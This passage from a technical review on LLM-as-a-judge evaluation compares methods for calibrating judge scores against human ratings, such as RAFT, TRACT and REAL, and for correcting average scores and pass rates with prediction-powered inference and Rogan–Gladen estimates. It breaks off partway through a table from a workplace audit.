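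Joint tables are more accurate when the combination of scores matters in a way that no weighted sum can capture. Zhu and colleagues built artificial data in which the label depended jointly on six judges' outputs. The table's error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 with about 512, which was enough to cover all the combinations. They found little sign of such patterns in the real benchmarks.

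The number of labels needed depends on the number of parameters, so a large panel doesn't necessarily need many. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, estimates one accuracy per judge and then corrects the panel's combined probability with three more parameters. On four pairwise benchmarks with 38 to 174 judges, the method usually gave better probabilities with the whole panel than with only its most accurate members. In principle, a judge that is right 30% of the time helps as much as one that is right 70% of the time, because the method can reverse the weaker judge's votes. Li recommends at least 30 labels.

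That figure needs checking, because the reported results look too good. On JudgeBench, the whole panel picked the right answer 73.9% of the time before the correction, and its average log loss afterwards was 0.016. Each wrong pick has a log loss of at least 0.69, so at most 2.3% of the corrected picks could be wrong. Adjusting one probability with three parameters shouldn't remove nearly all the errors. It could if almost all the correct answers had the same label, because the correction could then learn to predict that label every time.

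Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence for ordered ratings. They gave each of their four models its own correction and learned how to combine the predictions. The combination had a lower log loss than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model alone at every budget from 5 to 500 labels, by 0.008 to 0.090. But on speech with 10 to 20 labels, Llama alone beat the combination by 0.018 to 0.030. With so few labels, the evaluator can't reliably tell which model will do best, and choosing one by cross-validation did worse than combining all four in every case.

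## Predicting human ratings from explanations, and retraining the judge

Suppose a judge gives two answers a 4, but explains one score with "accurate, slightly wordy" and the other with "the main claim has no support". People would probably rate these answers differently, but any function of the score alone predicts the same rating for both. An evaluator can predict different ratings by also using the judge's explanations, or by retraining the judge to give the answers different scores.

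### Learning from the explanation

Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, keep the judge fixed and fit a small statistical model to its output. A language model first turns the judge's explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Here the list has 4,096 numbers and comes from the judge's own last layer. The least-squares version then predicts the human rating as

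*ĥ* = *c* + *w* · *j* + Σ *uᵢxᵢ*,

where *j* is the judge's score, the *xᵢ* are the numbers in the embedding, and human ratings determine the constant *c* and the weights *w* and *uᵢ*. If *w* is 1 and all the others are zero, the prediction is the judge's original score.

The multinomial version predicts a probability for each rating *k* from the judge's score distribution *p*:

P(*h* = *k*) ∝ exp(*cₖ* + *wₖ* · log *pₖ* + Σ *uₖᵢxᵢ*).

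If every *wₖ* is 1 and the other parameters are zero, this equals exp(log *pₖ*) = *pₖ*, the judge's original distribution. Unlike proportional-odds regression, the model treats the ratings as unordered categories, each with its own weights. On a five-level scale it has 20,490 parameters, compared with 4,098 for the least-squares version.

The researchers include the original score so that the new judge can always be at least as good as the old one. They prove that it becomes very likely to be at least as good as the number of labels grows, but the proof covers only a model with no penalty on large weights. With 4,098 parameters and a few hundred labels, such a model could fit the labels perfectly and predict new ones badly, so in practice they use a penalty. The penalty pulls all the weights toward zero, including *w*, the weight on the original score. When labels are scarce, the prediction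 therefore moves toward the average human rating rather than the judge's score. Penalising the distance between *w* and 1 would make the original judge the default, much as Morandi's Bayesian line does.

### What the explanations added

The experiments used two judges, Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2. People had rated summaries of online posts from 1 to 7 and the chat answers in HelpSteer2 from 0 to 4. The small models learned from 859 ratings of summaries and 2,030 ratings of chat answers. The table compares the small models with the original judges and with fine-tuning, which means training the whole judge further on the same ratings.

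| Judge | Method | Summaries: squared error | Summaries: correlation | Chat: squared error | Chat: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 | Original | 6.35 | 0.317 | 2.23 | 0.197 |
| Prometheus 2 | Least squares | 2.63 | 0.323 | 1.43 | 0.295 |
| Prometheus 2 | Multinomial | 3.24 | 0.318 | 1.66 | 0.171 |
| Prometheus 2 | Fine-tuned | 3.62 | 0.370 | 2.13 | 0.336 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 4.70 | 0.277 | 2.19 | 0.223 |
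| Llama 3.1 8B | Least squares | 2.70 | 0.225 | 1.37 | 0.290 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multinomial | 3.68 | 0.202 | 2.12 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 3.07 | 0.225 | 2.16 | 0.225 |

The least-squares model cut the squared error by more than a third in every case, but most of this improvement doesn't require the explanations. Predictions that have correlation *r* with the human ratings *h* must have a squared error of at least var(*h*) · (1 − *r*²). Llama's least-squares results therefore imply that the human ratings had a variance of at most about 2.84 for summaries and 1.49 for chat answers. An evaluator that predicted the average human rating every time would have a squared error equal to this variance.

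The same formula gives an estimate of the error of a straight line fitted only to the judge's score. For summaries, the error would be at most about 2.56 with Prometheus and 2.62 with Llama, slightly lower than for the models that also used the explanations. For chat answers, it would be about 1.43 with Prometheus, the same as with the explanations, and 1.42 with Llama, compared with 1.37 with the explanations. The explanations thus helped noticeably in only one of the four cases, chat answers with Llama. Sahoo and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a line fitted to the score alone, which is the baseline the more complex model should improve on.

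A larger judge, Llama 3.1 70B, helped more on the summaries. Its raw squared error was 5.14, but its scores had a correlation of 0.448 with the human ratings, so fitting a straight line to its scores could reduce the error to about 2.27.

The multinomial model is meant to predict individual human ratings exactly. On chat answers, it raised Llama's exact matches from 30.3% to 41.9%. But the correlation between its predictions and the human ratings was almost zero, so it probably gave nearly every answer the most common rating.

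The explanations were more useful for choosing between two responses. In the Offset Bias collection, one response in each pair contains a planted error. Llama, scoring each response separately, identified the better one 61.5% of the time. A model trained on 680 pairs that also used the difference between the two explanations' embeddings reached 80.0%. On Nectar, whose reference rankings come from GPT-4, the same method reduced accuracy from Llama's 64.2% to 63.5%. Planted errors may produce unusually recognisable explanations.

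### Asking the judge more questions

Free-form explanations may leave out something that matters to people. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) instead asked GPT-3.5 nine fixed questions about each conversation between a user and a technical support system. One was how satisfied the user would be, on a scale from 1 to 4. The others covered qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and use of citations.

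A small neural network takes the judge's probabilities for all nine answers and predicts how a particular person would answer each question. Its weights have one part shared by all raters and another specific to each rater, so it can learn that one person is generous and another cares about citations. Training begins with all nine questions and ends with satisfaction alone. The final prediction is the mean of the predicted distribution.

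The researchers trained the network on 741 sets of human ratings of synthetic conversations, then tested it on 223 real conversations, each rated by the person who took part in it.

| Prediction of satisfaction | Root mean squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's most likely score | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Mean of GPT-3.5's distribution | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Network using the satisfaction question only | 0.78 | 0.21 |
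| Network using all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Always predicting the average rating from the training data gives an error of 0.82, so the first two methods were worse than ignoring the conversation. The eight extra questions clearly helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the reported errors and correlations are inconsistent. On the synthetic conversations, the network's error was 0.40, compared with 0.82 for a constant prediction. Predictions that accurate must have a correlation of at least 0.87 with the ratings, but the reported correlation is 0.40.

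The researchers may have calculated the correlation separately for each rater and averaged the results. If so, much of the reduction in error could come from learning each rater's usual level. Removing the rater-specific weights did have the largest effect of any change to the network's design, raising the error on real conversations from 0.42 to 0.60.

Hashemi and colleagues also gave the network the rater's own answers to the eight extra questions, alongside GPT-3.5's probabilities, which raised the correlation on real conversations to about 0.72. With the rater's answers alone, the correlation was about 0.63. The questions therefore cover much of what determines satisfaction, and a better judge might improve the predictions considerably with the same questions.

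### Combining trait scores with quantile matching

*RULERS*, the method in Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, needs human ratings only of overall quality. It has three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist, which then stays the same for every text.
2. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence, which a program checks against the text. Averaging the items for each trait, such as organisation, gives trait scores.
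3. A regression predicts the human score from the trait scores, their squares and their products. Quantile matching then adjusts the predictions to the distribution of human scores.

The researchers fitted the third stage to 200 human scores. They also applied that stage to the overall score GPT-4o-mini gave when asked directly, to find out how much of the gain came from calibration. The table shows weighted kappa.

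| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Essays by English learners (DREsS) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Texts generated from data (WebNLG) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

On both sets of essays, the trait scores added about twice as much as calibration did. This makes sense for DREsS, where the overall human score is built from ratings of content, organisation and language. On summaries, the advantage over calibrated direct scores was no larger than the statistical uncertainty, and with 100 labels RULERS did worse (kappa of 0.339 versus 0.374).

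Without quantile matching, weighted kappa fell on all four datasets, for example from 0.708 to 0.657 on the argumentative essays. Quantile matching restores the spread of the scores, which raises kappa but usually increases squared error.

### Why the usual training loss ignores distance

All of these methods depend on what the fixed judge can detect. Retraining can change this, but language models are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, the log loss (−log *p*) of the correct token, which doesn't treat ratings as numbers. If the human rating is 1, a model that gives 1 a probability of 0.2 and 2 a probability of 0.8 has the same loss as one that puts the 0.8 on 5 instead.

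| Model | Cross-entropy | Expected score | Squared error of the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on a 2 | 1.61 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 on a 5 | 1.61 | 4.2 | 10.24 |

Cross-entropy penalises both models equally, although the second is much further off. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, therefore train the model on the squared error instead:

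loss = (Σ *k* · *pₖ* − *h*)².

RAFT uses the expected score during training, whereas the earlier RAIL method used it only to get predictions from an already trained model.

Cross-entropy can still produce good numerical predictions, because a flexible enough model trained on enough data learns the true probability of each rating, and therefore the right mean. In *Decoding-Based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) found that models trained with cross-entropy to write out numbers did as well on standard regression tasks as models with an ordinary numerical output. The squared-error loss should help mainly when data are limited.

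RAFT also has a weakness, because its loss depends only on the mean of the model's score distribution. If the human rating is 3, a model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has zero loss, just like a model that is certain of a 3. RAFT alone therefore does not ensure that the score distribution is suitable for estimating pass rates. Adding cross-entropy to the loss rewards the model for putting probability on the correct rating.

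### Training with written reasoning

RAFT trains a model to score without explaining. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, extend it to judges that write an explanation first. For an explanation *R* and reference score *h*, their loss is

*λ* · (Σ *k* · P(*k* | *R*) − *h*)² − log P(*R*, *h*).

The second term is the usual text loss, which teaches the model to write explanations and scores. The weight *λ* was 1 in most experiments.

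The explanations in the training data came from GPT-4, but a finished judge has to base its scores on its own explanations. A judge trained on GPT-4's explanations had a root mean squared error of 0.12 on the training items when it read those explanations and 0.63 when it wrote its own. To fix this mismatch, TRACT adds a second stage, in which the judge from the first stage writes a new explanation for every training item. The program replaces the score the judge gives with the original reference score, then trains a fresh copy of the base model on these new examples. The new judge's error was 0.45 with either the training explanations or its own.

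The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the Feedback Collection, about 100,000 examples with explanations and scores written by GPT-4. They tested the judges on four benchmarks: Feedback Bench, FLASK, Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between the reference scores and the scores given by versions of Mistral.

| Training loss | Explanations used in training | Score used | Correlation |
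|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Written | 0.557 |
| Squared error (RAFT) | None | Mean | 0.623 |
| Both | GPT-4's | Mean | 0.556 |
| Cross-entropy | Model's own | Written | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | Model's own | Mean | 0.617 |
| Both (TRACT) | Model's own | Mean | 0.650 |

With the model's own explanations, using the mean of the score distribution instead of the written score raised the correlation by 0.096, and adding the squared error to the loss raised it by another 0.033. Most of the gain therefore came from using the mean, which an evaluator can also compute for an existing judge if its token probabilities are available.

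The average correlation overstates how well all of these judges perform because it includes Feedback Bench, whose reference scores come from GPT-4, as do the training scores. TRACT reached 0.931 on Feedback Bench but only 0.518 to 0.593 on the other three benchmarks.

### Reinforcement learning with a graded reward

TRACT trains the model to imitate every explanation that the first stage produces, even if it leads to a bad score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, instead use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns to produce those that earn a higher reward. For each training item, the model writes 16 explanations. The reward for an explanation is

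*reward*(*R*) = −(Σ *k* · P(*k* | *R*) − *h*)² + *λ* · log P(*h* | *R*).

The first term is the negative squared error of the expected score, and the second increases with the probability of the reference score. Training makes an explanation more likely if its reward is above the average for the other 15 explanations, and less likely if it is below.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, changing the model changes only how often it produces each output. Here it also changes the reward, because the reward depends on the model's own probabilities. The product rule therefore gives two terms for the direction of each update:

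E[*reward*(*R*) · ∇log P(*R*) + ∇*reward*(*R*)].

The first term makes good explanations more common, and the second directly improves the score that follows each explanation.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the Feedback Collection and tested them on the same four benchmarks as TRACT. The table shows average Pearson correlations, with the mean as the score in every case.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
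|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.521 | 0.437 | 0.527 |
| Squared error and text loss, GPT-4's explanations | 0.556 | 0.619 | 0.626 |
| TRACT | 0.632 | 0.631 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for exact matches | 0.641 | 0.632 | – |
| REAL | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.710 |

A reward for exact matches barely improved on TRACT. So did a squared-error reward based on the model's most likely score, which gave Mistral a correlation of 0.634. Under both, two explanations that lead to a 5 get the same reward, even when their expected scores are 4.99 and 4.70, whereas REAL can give them different rewards. Leaving out the second term of the update reduced Mistral's correlation only from 0.679 to 0.673, so most of the improvement came from finding better explanations.

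The large gain for Qwen3-32B calls for some caution because the only other trained method in the comparison is the one in the second row. The paper calls this method RAFT, but its correlations for Mistral are identical on all four benchmarks to those of TRACT's first stage, which uses GPT-4's explanations. RAFT without explanations did much better in the TRACT experiments, with a correlation of 0.623 instead of 0.556. REAL's lead over the best supervised version of the 32-billion-parameter model might therefore be smaller.

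Training also didn't improve that model on every benchmark. On FLASK, its Spearman correlation was 0.604 before training, 0.529 after supervised training and 0.586 after REAL. A strong model can lose some of its ability to rank answers when it learns to imitate GPT-4's scores.

### Replacing the written score with a numerical output

A model can also predict a rating without writing anything. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) attaches a small network, called an output head, to a fixed language model. The language model reads the text and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The head starts with a learned summary vector and updates it three times. Each time, it calculates which tokens are most relevant to the current summary and adds information from their hidden states. A linear formula turns the final summary into a rating.

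Training uses the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, so a few badly wrong ratings have less influence on the result.

Su and Lease tested four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on six datasets. Two datasets covered sentence similarity, three translation quality, and one contained experts' ratings of statistical code written by language models. The table shows averages over all models and datasets, with errors as a percentage of each rating scale's range.

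| Method | Pearson correlation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a score | 0.550 | 25.1% |
| Linear model on hidden states | 0.444 | 23.1% |
| RAFT | 0.661 | 15.7% |
| RELISH | 0.729 | 12.6% |

The linear model had a lower correlation than asking for a score directly, even though it had access to the hidden states. A simple summary of those states evidently loses much of the relevant information, which may also help explain why the embeddings added so little in Sahoo and colleagues' experiments.

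RELISH trains 3.4 to 3.7 million parameters, compared with 21 to 134 million for RAFT. But RAFT was more accurate with fewer than 256 labelled examples, while RELISH was more accurate with more than 512. Starting with a model that can already write scores probably helps when there are few labels. RELISH also gives no explanation that a person could check, and its tests didn't include ratings of chat answers against a rubric.

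### Choosing among ordered levels

*Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Su and Liu, 2026) trains an essay judge to choose directly among the allowed scores. The method, DLOM, applies softmax only to the logits of the score tokens and minimizes cross-entropy over the score levels. A second version also penalizes the distance between the expected score and the human score.

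The text-only experiments used Qwen3-8B and about 13,000 school essays from the ASAP collections. People had rated several traits of the essays on scales that varied by topic. DLOM started from a judge that the researchers had already trained to write its scores. The average weighted kappa across traits was 0.646 for that judge, 0.685 for DLOM and 0.697 for DLOM with the distance penalty. An earlier essay-scoring system, ArTS, reached 0.689.

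Most of the improvement therefore came from the first version, which doesn't use the order of the scores. Its cross-entropy would stay the same if the levels were shuffled. DLOM's extra training may also account for some of the gain.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used a Qwen3 model that can read images and 1,054 essays about charts and diagrams. Ordinary text training gave a kappa of 0.492. Adding an ordinal penalty lowered it to between 0.472 and 0.481, while DLOM raised it to 0.504. Combining the predictions made with and without the images raised it further, to 0.516.

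### Labels, cost and changes to the rubric or model

The methods need very different amounts of data, and a change to the rubric or the model affects them in different ways.

| Method | Ratings used for training | After a change of rubric | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on explanations | 859 or 2,030 from people | Refit with new ratings | Refit |
| LLM-Rubric | 741 sets of nine answers from people | Collect answers to any new questions and retrain the network | Retrain the network |
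| RULERS | 200 from people | Make a new checklist and refit | Refit |
| TRACT and REAL | About 100,000 from GPT-4 | Put the new rubric in the prompt and check the scores | Repeat all the training |
| RELISH | Best with more than 512 | Retrain the head | Retrain the head |
| DLOM | About 1,000 or 13,000 rated essays | Retrain if the levels or their meaning change | Repeat all the training |

When only the judge's model changes, the evaluator can reuse the human ratings but has to run the new judge on the rated answers before refitting. A new rubric takes more work because people may have to rate those answers again.

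TRACT and REAL are better suited to rubrics that change often, because their training data contain about a thousand rubrics and the rubrics in Feedback Bench are all new to the model. However, high correlations on Feedback Bench show only that a judge can apply new rubrics much as GPT-4 does, so the evaluator still needs an anchor set.

The methods' computing requirements differ just as much. For the summaries, preparing the embeddings and fitting the least-squares model took about 0.8 minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the judge took 14 minutes. The extra steps then made each judgment take about 25% longer. With LLM-Rubric, the judge answers nine separate questions about every text. REAL needed eight high-end GPUs for the smaller models and 16 for the largest, partly because its results depend on the number of explanations per item. With four explanations instead of 16, Mistral's correlation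 was 0.637, barely above TRACT's 0.632.

Retraining the judge or attaching a RELISH head also requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models usually don't offer. The least-squares model and RULERS need only the judge's written output. Sahoo and colleagues found that embeddings from a small separate model predicted ratings about as well as the judge's own embeddings.

An evaluator with a few hundred human ratings should start by fitting a line or an ordinal model that predicts those ratings from the judge's scores. Explanations, trait scores or retraining are worth the extra effort only if they further reduce the error on held-out ratings.

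## Correcting averages and pass rates

Many evaluators want only one number for a whole system, such as the average rating of its answers or the share that would pass. They can correct this number without correcting each score, because errors on individual answers affect it only through their average. To measure that average error, they need a random sample of answers that people have also rated.

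### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose the judge in the worked table rates 1,000 more answers from the same source, and its ratings average 4.05. On the 100 answers that people also rated, the judge's ratings were on average 0.90 higher than people's. If those 100 are a random sample, the judge's ratings are probably about 0.90 too high on the other 1,000 as well, so people would give them an average of about 4.05 − 0.90 = 3.15.

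Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference (PPI). With *N* answers that only the judge has rated and *n* labelled answers, which people have rated too,

estimate = mean of *j* over the *N* answers − mean of (*j* − *h*) over the *n* labelled answers.

The first mean has expected value E[*j*], and the second has expected value E[*j*] − E[*h*]. The difference between these expected values is E[*h*], the human average, whatever mistakes the judge makes.

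A constant offset gives the same corrected average. PPI adds a standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true human average. The two means come from different answers, so their variances add up:

var(*j*) / *N* + var(*j* − *h*) / *n* = 0.49 / 1,000 + 0.51 / 100 = 0.0056.

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.075.

| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
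|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 judge ratings | 4.05 | 0.022 | 4.01 to 4.09 |
| 100 human ratings | 3.20 | 0.111 | 2.98 to 3.42 |
| PPI | 3.15 | 0.075 | 3.00 to 3.30 |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but it is badly wrong because it doesn't correct for the judge's leniency. An evaluator using only human ratings would need about 220 of them (1.24 / 0.0056) to match PPI's precision, so adding the judge improves precision as much as about 120 extra human labels would.

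### How much weight the judge should get

PPI can also make an estimate worse. Its uncertainty depends mostly on var(*j* − *h*), which is larger than var(*h*) if the judge's scores vary a lot but don't follow people's. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight *λ*:

estimate = mean of *h* + *λ* · (mean of *j* over the *N* answers − mean of *j* over the *n* labelled answers).

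A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, because the two judge averages have the same expected value. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the weight with the lowest variance, which is

*λ* = cov(*j*, *h*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) · var(*j*)).

In the worked example, the weight is 0.61 / (1.1 × 0.49) = 1.13. It is above 1 because the judge's ratings are less spread out than people's. As the number of judge ratings grows, the weight approaches 1.24, the slope of the least-squares line fitted to the earlier worked table. The tuned estimate is 3.14 with a standard error of 0.074, so tuning makes little difference here. It matters much more when the slope of that line is below one half, because ordinary PPI is then less precise than the human ratings alone.

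With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

(var(*h*) / *n*) · (1 − *r*² · *N* / (*N* + *n*)),

where *r* is the correlation between judge and human ratings. The gain depends on *r*² because this is the share of the variance in human ratings that a straight line can predict from the judge's scores. Plenty of judge ratings can remove that share of the sampling error, but only more human ratings can reduce the rest. With unlimited judge ratings, *n* labels are worth *n* / (1 − *r*²).

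| Correlation with human ratings | What 100 labels are worth, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.78 (worked table) | 258 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

Many of the judges in earlier sections had correlations of around 0.5, which would save an evaluator at most a quarter of the labels.

Adding more judge ratings soon stops helping much. In the worked example, 1,000 judge ratings make the 100 labels as informative as 226, and no number of judge ratings could make them more informative than 258. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a similar limit when estimating how many of the top four results of a shopping search are relevant. Thirty labelled searches gave a standard error of 4.45. Adding 60,000 searches judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 labelled searches would give on their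 own. Adding only 3,000 judged searches did nearly as well, and at the same price per search they would have cost $47 instead of $946.

PPI++ uses a single slope, so it loses some precision when the relationship between judge and human ratings is curved. Chen and colleagues show that the most efficient method replaces each judge score with the average human rating at that score and applies PPI to the results. In their simulations with a three-level judge, this method gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the human averages were unevenly spaced. The averages in the worked table (1.8, 3.1 and 4.3) are almost evenly spaced, so replacing the scores would raise *r*² only from 0.612 to 0.613.

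An evaluator who fits such a correction shouldn't measure its remaining error on the same answers. Isotonic regression, for example, always has an average error of zero on the answers used to fit it, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Lyu and Thompson avoid this problem by splitting the labelled answers into five parts. They fit the correction on four parts, measure its error on the fifth, and repeat until they have measured the error on every part.

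### Why pass rates need their own calibration

With a pass mark of 4, people pass 42 of the 100 answers in the worked table and the judge passes 80. Isotonic regression corrects the judge's average exactly, but only 30 answers pass on the corrected scores. It changes the judge's 4s to 3.1, so all 50 of those answers fail, although people passed 15 of them. The 30 answers that the judge scored 5 still pass, with a corrected score of 4.3, although people failed three of them.

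The evaluator should instead estimate the probability of passing at each judge score, P(*h* ≥ 4 | *j*), and average these probabilities over all answers. By the counts in the worked table, these are 0, 0.30 and 0.90 for judge scores of 3, 4 and 5. Their average is

0.20 × 0 + 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.42,

which matches the human pass rate. The match is automatic on the answers used for fitting. On new answers, the evaluator only has to count how often the judge gives each score. Proportional-odds regression can supply the probabilities if there are too few labels at some scores.

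A correction should therefore target the quantity the evaluator will report. The evaluator can use the same labels to compute separate corrections for the average rating, the share of answers rated 4 or higher, and the share rated 1.

### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

An older correction for pass rates comes from medical testing, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. It uses two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If people would pass a share *θ* of the answers, the judge's pass rate is

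*p* = sensitivity · *θ* + (1 − specificity) · (1 − *θ*),

and solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the worked table, the judge passed all 42 answers that people passed, so its sensitivity is 1. It failed only 20 of the 58 that people failed, so its specificity is 0.345. The correction turns its pass rate of 0.80 into (0.80 + 0.345 − 1) / (1 + 0.345 − 1) = 0.42.

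The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is also the factor by which the judge shrinks differences between systems. With a *J* of 0.345, if two systems' human pass rates are ten points apart, the judge's pass rates will be only about 3.5 points apart. The correction multiplies this gap by 1 / 0.345, or about 2.9, and multiplies any random error by the same amount.

Suppose the judge gave a 3 to 220 of the 1,000 further answers, a 4 to 510 and a 5 to 270, which gives the average of 4.05 from above. The next table shows the results of applying each method to these answers and the 100 labels.

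| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 42.0% | 4.9 | 100 |
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 78.0% | 1.3 | – |
| Rogan–Gladen | 36.2% | 12.2 | 16 |
| PPI on the judge's passes and fails | 40.0% | 5.0 | 96 |
| PPI++ on the judge's passes and fails | 41.0% | 4.5 | 120 |
| PPI++ on the probabilities of passing | 39.8% | 3.8 | 171 |

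Rogan–Gladen does much worse here than ignoring the judge because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It makes no direct use of the fact that people passed 42 of 100 randomly chosen answers. The last two rows differ because converting the judge's scores to passes and fails removes the distinction between answers scored 4, which people pass 30% of the time, and answers scored 5, which they pass 90% of the time.

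For a rating on five levels, the sensitivity-and-specificity method needs the full table of P(*j* | *h*), and the evaluator has to solve for the share of answers at each human level. The evaluator can't do that with this judge because it uses only three scores, which don't provide enough equations to find five shares.

### How the corrections compare in tests

Chen and colleagues prove that, with random labelling and large samples, PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. PPI++ with the best weight has even lower variance, and no standard estimator is more precise when both the judge's and people's ratings are pass or fail. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

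They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the labels were a random 10% of the 414 to 494 votes for each pair of models. The table shows the average widths of the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate across 1,000 random choices of labels.

| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
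| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers most of the range from 0 to 1 is useless in practice. The table omits the interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, which by the usual formula would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, narrower than any in the table. The judges were too weak to help much, since even the best combination of judge and models had a *J* of only 0.46, which corresponds to an *r*² of about 0.2.

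*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and compared correcting for misclassification with calibrating the judge's continuous scores. Both methods produced reliable intervals, but calibration had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the misclassification correction, and intervals that were nine times narrower. The misclassification correction required pass-or-fail verdicts, so part of calibration's advantage may come from keeping the full scores, as in the last row of the worked example.

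More efficient methods can also use error rates. Chen and colleagues fitted the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood, which matches PPI++ in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, and one version lets the error rates differ between groups of answers.

### Using one system's labels for another

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its higher variance, because it can remain correct when the labelled answers come from a different source. If people would pass 60% of a new system's answers and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge passes 86.2%. Using the old labels, Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 60%. PPI subtracts the judge's old average error of 38 points and gives 48%, which is too low because the average error depends on how many answers are bad.

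This correction works only if the judge's verdict depends on nothing except whether people would pass the answer. If the new system's bad answers are more convincing, specificity might fall from 0.345 to 0.245. With a true pass rate of 42%, the judge would then pass 85.8% of answers, and Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates would give an estimate of 59%. The drop in specificity raises the judge's pass rate by about 6 points, which the correction magnifies to an error of 17 points.

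Error rates are especially unlikely to be stable when ratings are graded. In the worked table, the judge passes none of the answers that people rated 1, 56% of those they rated 2 and 88% of those they rated 3. A better system's failures will usually include a larger share of near misses, so the judge's specificity will be lower for that system even if its pass rate at each human rating stays the same.

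Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied comparisons of two systems that use one shared set of error rates. In a simulation, the second system was truly 5 points better, and the judge's *J* on the first system was 0.3. When *J* on the second system was 0.6, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the truth than the uncorrected judge's. PPI++ with separate labels for each system remained reliable throughout.

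Fiedler found the same problem in real data. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged answers that two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

| Subject | Judge | *J* on Gemma's answers | *J* on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
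| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences in mathematics could be due to chance, but those in biology are too large for that. In biology, a comparison with shared error rates ranked the less accurate model higher, and its confidence interval excluded the right answer.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system and the difference in *J* between systems, with intervals. If the interval for the difference includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, because a small sample can miss a real difference. Checking also requires human labels for every system, which undoes much of the reduction in labeling work from sharing. Once an evaluator has human labels for a random sample of each system's outputs, PPI++ is the better choice.

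### Corrections in the workplace audit

Lyu and Thompson tested these corrections in their audit of workplace tasks, where the pass mark is 7 out of 9. Isotonic regression reduced the mean bias to at most 0.003 points for each of the 32 judge configurations that scored nearly all the responses. But the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. For the best corrected judge, the errors in predicting a worker's rating had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 for guessing the same rating every time.

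The table shows the errors in the pass rate after different corrections, with the median and the largest error across the configurations.

| Correction | Median error (percentage points) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 58.1 |
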